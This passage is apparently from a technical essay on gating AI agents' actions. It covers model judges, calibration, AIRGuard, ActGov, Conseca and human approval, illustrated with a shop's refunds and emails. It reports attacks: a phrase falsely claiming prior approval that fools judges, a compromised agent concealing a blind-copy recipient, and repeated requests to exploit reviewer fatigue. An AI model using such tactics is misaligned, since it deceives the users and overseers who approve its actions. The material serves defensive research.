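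Ordinary measures of success can hide this problem. On three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, the official scoring gave full marks to changes that agents made after losing permission, because it compares only the final state of the database.

The shop's running total needs the same treatment as an approval. If two refunds of 190 dollars arrive together, the payment system may check both against a total of zero, and both may pass. The system therefore has to read the total, compare it with the limit and add the new amount in the same database transaction that commits it to making the payment.

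## Context that a model has to judge

The shop still has no rule for `send_email`, because the harm an email can do depends on its wording. Suppose the shop wants a person to check any email that contains another customer's personal data. That rule takes one line to write, but something has to read each email before the engine can apply the rule.

### Semantic attributes

A semantic attribute is one whose value must be determined by reading text, because no database holds it. Examples are whether an email contains personal data and whether an action serves the user's task. A program can search an email for card numbers, but it would miss "the lady in flat 4 who has just had an operation", which reveals a person's health without naming her. When an agent sends thousands of emails, a language model or classifier, called a model judge, usually interprets the text and returns a value for the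 attribute.

A proof about a policy covers only the values the engine receives, and here one of them is the judge's answer. If the judge misses 5% of the emails that contain another customer's data, and no other rule stops them, the verified policy misses the same 5%.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge often returns a score, and the gate blocks an action if the score reaches a threshold. For the shop, blocking an email means holding it for approval. Suppose the agent writes 1,000 emails a day, and 20 of them contain another customer's data. This table uses invented figures:

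| Threshold, out of 100 | Harmful emails missed | Harmless emails blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 980 (1%) |
| 50 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 49 of 980 (5%) |
| 20 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 294 of 980 (30%) |

A lower threshold catches more leaks but delays more honest mail. Ray describes the best available trade-off as a curve. Let $I$ be the information available before the action runs. For each miss rate $\beta$, the curve gives the lowest possible rate of false blocks:

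$$\text{roc}_I(\beta) = \min\{P(\text{block} \mid \text{harmless}) : P(\text{allow} \mid \text{harmful}) \leq \beta\}$$

The minimum is over every rule that uses only $I$, including rules that make random choices. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best rule blocks an action when the information is sufficiently more likely to come from a harmful action than from a harmless one. Any wrapper (extra code around the judge) is also a rule that uses $I$, so it can't get below the curve. If the thresholds in the table already make the best use of the scores, no processing of those scores will give the shop both 5% misses and 5% false blocks.

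If $I$ is the judge's score, the limit is that judge's own curve. If $I$ is the full text of the email, the limit is what an ideal reader could achieve, and a better judge may come closer to it. More information can also lower the limit. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge that sees only the call can't tell the two apart. When Ray included the source of each instruction, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized call the higher score in almost every pair. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored the rest equally, so extra information helps only if the judge can use it.

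A second judge doesn't necessarily help either. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from policy engines. The best model wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but also blocked 171 lawful requests.

Errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge misses each harmful email independently with probability 0.05, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

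### A judge in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a deployed judge. Auto mode replaces the user's approval of many actions in the coding agent Claude Code. Users had been approving 93% of the requests. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, and the judge reasons at length only about the actions that the filter flags.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
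| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes most false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

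The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps out most text an attacker could write. It also improved performance on the real cases, although an ideal reader could never do worse with more text. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode had become the default for several subscription plans.

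### A calibrated guarantee

The shop can choose a threshold that limits misses without knowing how the judge works. Ray uses conformal calibration, a method that sets the threshold from past examples. Suppose the shop has collected $n$ emails that contain another customer's data, each session has at most $H$ emails, and the shop will accept a probability $\delta$ that a session leaks such data. It sorts the judge's scores for the $n$ examples and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, where

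$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H} \right\rfloor$$

With 99 examples, one email per session and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new harmful email resembles the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold.

With ten emails per session, $k$ is 0 and the gate has to block every email. The shop would need 199 examples before the gate could let any through. The shop can avoid dividing by $H$ by calibrating on whole sessions, but then it needs examples of complete sessions.

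The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the shop might have collected, so one unlucky set can give a worse threshold. It also doesn't limit false blocks, which were the main problem in Ray's test of 23 judges. The judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Their AUROC scores ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models did not consistently do better.

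When the target was to miss at most 5% of attackers' goals, every judge's threshold blocked everything, because the calibration set, half of the 35 goals, was too small. At a 10% target, the threshold for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, missed 1.0% of attackers' goals but blocked 78.0% of ordinary tasks. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the upper bound was 26.4%, so the data could not confirm that it met the target. The judges saw the instructions but not who had given them, which may have made their task harder than a real gate's.

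Scores on a fixed list also don't show how a gate will perform in use, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with and without a gate. A gate that used a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but blocked 78% of all tool calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate paired run of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. In those five, a refusal apparently led the agent onto a path where the attack worked.

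### When an attacker can change what the judge reads

Calibration fails under attack because attackers don't write emails that resemble the shop's examples. They can look for wording that gets a low score. Ray added one short phrase, a false claim of prior approval, to each of the 35 attackers' goals and kept the threshold fixed at 0.5. These are the results for five of the 11 judges:

| Judge | Missed without the phrase | Missed with the phrase |
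| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9% | 80.0% |
| Nova Pro | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.6% | 77.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges. The changes for the other three could be due to chance, including those for two Claude models that caught more attacks when the phrase was present. Testing one phrase is a weak test, because a judge that resists it might not resist an attacker who tries many.

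Let $\bar{\eta}$ be the largest increase in the miss rate that an attacker can cause at any threshold, using changes up to a given size. The guarantee then becomes

$$P(\text{harm in a session}) \leq \min(1,\; \delta + H\bar{\eta})$$

The increase for Gemma-2-9B was 57 points, so even with one email per session, a 5% guarantee would weaken to 62% or worse. The shop could compensate by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it knew an upper limit for $\bar{\eta}$ below $\delta/H$. Testing attacks gives only a lower limit, because a better attack may exist.

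### Letting the judge only raise the tier

The shop can also limit the damage a misled judge can do. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that records who granted the current task's authority, which operations and targets it covers, and when it expires. The authority must come from the user, a trusted policy or explicit consent, and a web page or a tool's output can't add to it.

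The guard first checks whether this record covers the proposed action. For sensitive actions, it also rates the risk as low, ambiguous or high, based on whether the task needs the action's effect and whether the action resembles a known attack. A high rating can lead to inspection, isolation or refusal. A low rating can't authorize an action that the record doesn't cover. This extends grant integrity to tiers. The record sets the base tier, and the judge can only raise it.

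Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on 150 tasks, of which 50 were harmless and 100 malicious:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0%, 6.0% | 94.0%, 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0%, 1.0% | 90.0%, 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.0%, 4.0% | 86.0%, 75.0% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27.0%, 3.0% | 90.0%, 78.0% |

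Putting the same policy in GPT-5.4-mini's prompt, with no guard outside the model, reduced the attack success rate only from 22% to 17%. On another benchmark of harmful add-ons for agents, AIRGuard cut the rate for Sonnet from 36.3% to 5.5%, and completion of harmless tasks fell from 88% to 84%.

In three of the four published case studies, the attack needed permission to execute code, which the task had not granted, so AIRGuard could stop it without an accurate risk rating. The judge matters more when the record does cover the action. Of 17 attacks that got past AIRGuard on two GPT models in the second benchmark, 11 succeeded because the guard did not flag the decisive step as risky. A judge that can only raise the tier is therefore safe to add, but it cannot replace a strict base tier.

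### Giving the judge a fixed set of values

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the judge can return. It converts each proposed action into a set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. Ordinary code fills in some records, such as whether the task permits the tool. A language model fills in those that require reading, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content. Logical operations combine these into further records, and fixed rules then allow or deny the action.

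Because the records have finitely many values, an SMT solver can check the rules against safety requirements before deployment. If the solver finds a counterexample, a model revises the rules. Zhang and colleagues deploy a policy only when no counterexample remains.

AgentDyn is a benchmark in which agents must often take legitimate instructions from outside material. On it, ActGov lowered the attack success rate from 3.6–11.1%, depending on the model, to at most 0.7%. DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 76.7% to 60.0%, while Qwen3.6-flash's stayed at 66.7%. With ActGov, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. But the policies did not transfer well. With a policy developed on AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn.

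Zhang and colleagues say the fixed format prevents hostile instructions from "directly influencing the final policy evaluation". The rule accepts only "user" or "untrusted", so hostile text can't reach it directly. But the judge still reads that text, and it can wrongly return "user" for an account number that came from a ticket. The rule then permits the payment, even though the solver found no fault in the rule.

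Other results support this objection. Ray's judges also had a fixed set of answers, the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and one phrase still changed their answers. When Jing and colleagues forced two models to answer in a fixed format, both gave a usable decision every time, whereas the smaller one had previously failed to do so in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. But the smaller model still approved up to six of the 80 forbidden operations, and the larger one rejected five or six of the 80 lawful ones. The attacks in ActGov's benchmarks are meant to redirect the agent, so their low success rates are weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker targeted the model that fills in the records.

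A fixed set of values lets the shop calculate the worst outcome before deployment. A solver can find the effective tier, which here is the lowest tier that any of the judge's possible answers would give. Nothing the attacker writes can push the tier below that through the judge, so the shop can check in advance whether it is acceptable. But as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES, a small set of values gives no protection if one of them counts as an approval.

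### Writing a policy before the attacker's text arrives

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and context that the developer has marked as trusted, but not emails or web pages, so text in them can't alter the policy. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy.

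For example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. Conseca's policy allows Alice to send mail to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting mail. Each rule includes a plain-English reason that a person can review.

In a small test, Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, on 20 file and email tasks. They averaged the results over five trials:

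| Policy | Tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| No changes of any kind | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The test of inappropriate actions used one email, which contained an instruction to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in urgent emails. A single email is weak evidence of resistance to attack, but the test shows that policies written for each task can permit an action in one setting and block it in another.

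The model that writes the policy can still make mistakes. In the example for Alice, the stated reason is that recipients must be on the list of work users, but the rule checks only whether the address contains "@work.com". It therefore also accepts unlisted work addresses and outside addresses whose domain starts with "work.com". Conseca relies on experts to notice when a rule doesn't match its stated reason. The prototype also trusts file names, which an attacker can sometimes choose.

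Tsai and Bagdasarian identify two fundamental limits. The policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that sees only trusted context can't predict actions that depend on untrusted data, such as the tasks in a manager's email. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that an agent under an attacker's control could learn what the policy allows and combine permitted steps into a harmful sequence, because Conseca checks each action separately.

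The shop would gain little from Conseca for ordinary tickets. Because the customer's text is untrusted, the model would see only the shop's standing instruction to handle the ticket. It would write much the same policy for every ticket, so the shop might as well write that policy once and verify it. The method suits a personal assistant better, since its user is trusted and asks for something different each time.

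### A rule for the shop's emails

The shop can now write a rule for `send_email`. An email is in tier 1 if it goes to the logged-in customer's address on file, and in tier 2 if it goes anywhere else. A judge reads the body and raises the email to tier 2 if it finds another customer's personal data, but it cannot lower the tier.

Whatever the judge concludes, this protects the shop from a ticket that tells the agent to email an outsider. But if a customer persuades the agent to reveal someone else's address in a reply, only the judge can stop the email, because it goes to the customer's own email address on file and so has a base tier of 1.

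The shop can make this leak less likely by limiting what the agent can read. If the agent's database login for each ticket covers only that customer's records, it can disclose another customer's address only if the address reaches it some other way, such as in a note that staff attached to the wrong order. For routine messages, the shop can use templates and have ordinary code fill in the order number and amount from the customer's own records, so there is no free text to judge. The judge then checks only the remaining emails, and the shop can set a low threshold because there are fewer legitimate messages to delay.

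## Whether a fixed rule can be both safe and useful

The shop's rules work best when its own records contain the deciding fact, such as which account paid for an order. Suppose a customer writes that a 500-dollar lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund to the card that paid for it. The shop's records confirm the order, price, card and delivery, but they don't show whether the lamp is broken. The shop owes the refund if it is, but if the lamp is intact, a refund would give the customer a free lamp.

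Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can prevent all attacks of this kind without also blocking some legitimate actions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some actions are appropriate only if a certain claim is true, and the system cannot verify the claim.
2. An attacker can make the system receive the same information when the claim is false.
3. A policy must respond in the same way whenever it receives the same information.
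4. The policy therefore either allows some attacks or blocks some legitimate actions.

### Contextual integrity

The argument needs a standard for when an action is appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take theirs from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that the content of a piece of information does not determine who may pass it to whom. That depends on the norms of the setting. A patient's diagnosis may go from a clinic to a specialist, for instance, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which also apply to an agent's actions:

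| Parameter | Question about an action | Answer for the lamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Who made the request? | The logged-in customer |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The holder of the card that paid |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The shop's money |
| Information type | What does the request ask for? | A refund of 500 dollars |
| Transmission principle | Under what condition may it happen? | The lamp arrived broken |

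False context can concern any of the five. The shop can confirm the first four from its records, so only the last is open.

Even if all five values are correct, an attacker can try to change the agent's view of what is legitimate, for instance by warning that not replying will lose the user an important client. If the warning is true, replying serves the user's interests. An agent that follows contextual integrity can't dismiss such appeals outright, because the theory allows people to revise a norm after weighing the interests, values and purposes involved. The formal version of the argument avoids this difficulty by taking the norm as given.

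### Two worlds with the same evidence

Let $w^+$ be the world in which the lamp arrived broken and $w^-$ the world in which it arrived intact. In either world, the engine receives an observation with two parts:

$$O_V(w) = (z_V(w),\, u_V(w))$$

Here $V$ stands for the checks available to the shop, $z_V$ for the information those checks have verified, and $u_V$ for the rest. The order and payment records belong to $z_V$, and the ticket belongs to $u_V$. A dishonest customer can write the same ticket as an honest one, so $O_V(w^+) = O_V(w^-)$.

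Let $p$ be the probability that the policy pays the refund after this observation. It must be the same in both worlds, because the policy has nothing else to go on. In $w^+$ the policy wrongly blocks the refund with probability $1 - p$, and in $w^-$ it wrongly pays with probability $p$. Therefore

$$P(\text{block} \mid w^+) + P(\text{pay} \mid w^-) = (1 - p) + p = 1$$

A policy that always pays refunds will pay every thief, and one that never pays will fail every honest customer. A policy that tosses a coin is wrong half the time, whether the customer is honest or a thief. Grant integrity, as Rathee and colleagues define it, doesn't avoid this trade-off, because it means never paying ($p = 0$) any refund that depends on the ticket.

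The two probabilities add up to 1, but the policy doesn't necessarily get half of all requests wrong. If one lamp claim in a thousand is false, a policy that always pays gets one request in a thousand wrong.

The theorem also doesn't show how often such pairs of worlds occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect them to become more common as agents work with less supervision. In their experiments, forged user messages fooled email assistants, but the assistants' own records could have exposed many of the forgeries, so the results don't show how common such pairs are.

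### Replies to the premises

Verification can make the first premise false. If the engine looks up finance's approval instead of relying on the ticket, its observations differ between the two worlds, so the theorem no longer applies to them.

The claim about the lamp is harder to verify. The shop could ask the customer to send it back and pay once the warehouse has inspected it. The inspection would show whether the lamp is broken, but not whether it arrived that way or the customer dropped it. Returning it also costs postage and makes honest customers wait. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification helps, but point out that each method covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims.

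Some tasks don't require any unverifiable claims. If the shop refunds any item that customers return within 30 days, the decision depends on a date and a warehouse record, and the reason for the return is irrelevant. This rule is simpler, but it means the shop accepts some returns that it could have refused.

The second premise requires an attacker who can reproduce the honest customer's evidence exactly. The theorem allows for limits on the attacker's access and budget. To make a false claim about a lamp, for example, someone must first buy a lamp or take over the account of a customer who did. False claims may also look different on average, perhaps because thieves reuse photographs. Let $p_H$ and $p_F$ be the probabilities that the policy pays an honest and a false claim, and let TV be the total variation distance between the evidence in the two cases. The inequality that limits policies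 based on summaries then gives

$$(1 - p_H) + p_F \geq 1 - \text{TV}$$

With a distance of 0.4, the two error rates add up to at least 0.6. A judge's error curve sets the same kind of limit. Attackers can reduce the distance by copying honest tickets.

The third premise is difficult to dispute because the observation includes everything the policy can use, such as the customer's history and the results of every check. A policy that learns from experience is still a function of what it has received, and using random numbers only changes $p$. The argument therefore also applies to policies that learn or randomize, although the phrase "fixed policy" may suggest otherwise.

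The last step assumes that the system must either allow or block the action. The shop's system can also send it to a person, as it does with a 500-dollar refund, which is in tier 2.

### Sending the decision to a person

A reviewer helps only by finding out something the engine can't. They might, for example, phone the customer or ask for a video of the lamp. In the theorem, the reviewer counts as another means of verification. If the reviewer sees only the ticket and the order record, they can't tell the two worlds apart either, so the reviewer's error rates also add up to 1. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes a similar objection to confirmation prompts, which don't help if the user doesn't know that a harmless-looking file in a shared folder is sensitive.

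Reviewers may also click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". By August 2026, users of Claude Code were approving 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe.

Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than they would on their own projects, and Anthropic was making a case for its classifier, but the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large.

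Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may pay more attention to an occasional question about a whole task, but they may also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

Many users avoid the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effects.

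People also trust an agent that is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate. The researchers had compromised the agents, for instance by hiding a note in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything questionable when the sole warning was a general disclaimer. A reminder beside every response raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. Nobody had asked the participants to look for attacks, so the shop's refund staff might do better.

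### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and asks to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch such cases. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

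| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

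People approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information, but reviews took at least twice as long with the two most detailed screens as with the short description. The difference in unsafe approvals between those two screens could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several steps, people using either screen approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

Better presentation may also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small but important errors in the record of the agent's steps. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

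Products in use often show much less than the fuller screens in these studies. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action. For the lamp, the shop's screen should also show the customer's earlier claims and any photographs.

### Binding an approval to one action

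An approval can fail even if the reviewer is careful, because the agent may describe the action misleadingly or a different action may run after the reviewer approves. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) therefore requires that a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and that the approval commits to exactly the action that executes.

In one test, a user asks a compromised agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address and leaves this out of its description of the email. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all of them refused it when they saw a card on which trusted code had listed both recipients.

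Across 23 attacks, the card raised the models' detection rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The results show that the agent's description can leave out the fact that an attentive reviewer needs. No people took part, so the test didn't measure how often a person would notice the extra recipient.

Like CXI, Kodathala and colleagues' design executes only the exact call that the reviewer approved. It also creates the reviewer's card from that call, and the reviewer's phone signs the approval. If an approval covers a whole session, a compromised agent can change the arguments or use the approval twice. In simulations, both attacks succeeded every time against such a system and never against the proposed design. Kodathala and colleagues also examined existing software for running agents. They could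 determine whether an action can change between approval and execution in eight systems, and in four of them it could.

Similarly, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that a person authenticating a remote payment see the amount and the payee. Any change to either invalidates the authentication code. Agents need a broader rule, because the harm in an email may lie in its body or a hidden recipient. In the simulations, an approver who saw only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for one who saw the full card.

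Binding does not prevent reviewer fatigue, so a compromised agent can keep submitting requests until a tired reviewer approves one. Even with limits on the number of requests, this attack succeeded 45 to 60% of the time against a simulated reviewer with assumed error rates.

### The cost of each error

If the shop can't avoid both errors for lamp claims, it can compare what they cost. Let $q$ be the share of such requests that are forged. Suppose each forged refund costs the shop $L = 500$ dollars and each honest refund that it delays costs $D = 5$ dollars in staff time and lost goodwill. Assume for now that a reviewer always finds out the truth. If the engine pays unattended with probability $p$, the expected cost per request is

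$$C(p) = q\,p\,L + (1 - q)(1 - p)\,D$$

For a fixed $q$, this is a straight line in $p$, so the cheapest choice is to pay everything unattended or review everything. Paying unattended is cheaper if $qL < (1 - q)D$, which means

$$q < \frac{D}{L + D} = \frac{5}{505} \approx 1\%$$

Real reviewers miss some forgeries. If they catch a share $r$, the threshold becomes $D/(rL + D)$. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it rises to about 6.8%. The threshold rises because careless review prevents less fraud, so fraud must be more common to justify the delays, not because unattended refunds are any safer.

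The formula treats $q$ as fixed, but attackers control it. If 0.5% of lamp claims are forged, paying without review costs 2.50 dollars per request and perfect review costs about 4.98. Once thieves learn that the shop pays these claims automatically, the share of forged claims may rise to 2%. Paying without review then costs 10 dollars per request, while perfect review costs 4.90.

Random review can still make sense because attackers respond to the policy. Suppose a thief gains 500 dollars if a false claim escapes review and loses 50 dollars if it doesn't, perhaps through the loss of a customer account. If $p$ is the chance of escaping review, trying is worthwhile when $500p > 50(1 - p)$, or when $p$ is above about 9%. The shop would therefore have to review about 91% of claims to deter such thieves. If failure cost them 2,000 dollars, reviewing 20% would be enough, but an online shop can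 rarely impose a penalty that large.

The European payment rules use this kind of threshold in practice. They normally require strong authentication, which combines at least two independent elements, such as a password and a phone. Payment companies may skip it for a low-risk remote payment if the amount is below a set limit, a real-time check finds no warning signs, and the company's fraud rate is at or below a reference rate. The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type over 90 days. If it exceeds the reference rate for two consecutive quarters, the company must stop using the exemption until the fraud rate has been at or below the reference rate for one quarter.

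The shop could use the same approach by putting lamp claims in tier 1 only while the measured share of forgeries among them stays below 1%. But thieves could profit for months before the measured share reached 1%. The shop would also have to keep investigating a random sample of claims, because it may never otherwise learn that a claim it paid without review was false.

### What a perfect check would need to know

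The security test of Siu and colleagues relies on five idealized functions, called oracle functions, which specify what a system must know to judge an action in context.

| Function | What it determines | Current approximations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $H_p$ | The objective that the user's prompt authorizes | Careful prompt design |
| $H_{Tr}$ | Whether the steps so far serve that objective | Model judges, detectors of task drift |
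| $H_a$ | Whether the proposed action serves it | Model judges, filters on tools |
| $I$ | Which inputs acted as instructions for the action | Coarse methods that examine the model's internals |
| $\mathcal{L}$ | Where each input came from | Provenance tracking outside the model |

The formula for the test combines these functions with the permission graph, much of which ordinary access control can supply.

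The functions $H_{Tr}$ and $H_a$ require judgments about meaning, so their approximations share the errors of model judges. These approximations can still be useful. On AgentDojo, two defences that approximate $H_a$ reduced the success rate of attacks by 86% and 88%. Defences that only marked outside text or repeated the user's prompt, as rough substitutes for $I$ or $\mathcal{L}$, reduced it by at most 28%. One of the two stronger defences also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

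The approximation of $I$ is probably the least developed, because it requires finding which part of a long input caused a model's output. Siu and colleagues call this an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. A model's output about which instruction it followed may be a rationalization.

Their formula also has a gap, because its source condition can never change the result. That condition holds if every instruction comes from an authenticated source or if the action serves the objective, and the formula separately requires the action to serve the objective. In one of their examples, a cooking agent uses the payment card specified on a recipe page. They call this a violation because only the user may choose the card, but the formula would allow it because the purchase serves the task. It could also allow a genuine refund to be sent to an account specified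 in a ticket. A better formula would specify who may determine each protected argument.

Even perfect versions of the five functions would not settle the lamp claim. They take as inputs the prompt, the agent's model and memory, its earlier steps and observations, and the proposed action. These are the same whether the lamp arrived broken or intact, so the functions return the same answers either way. Siu and colleagues include the state of the environment in their definition of context, but none of the five functions takes it as an input. A complete check would also need the lamp's condition on arrival, which the shop can learn only from evidence beyond the ticket.
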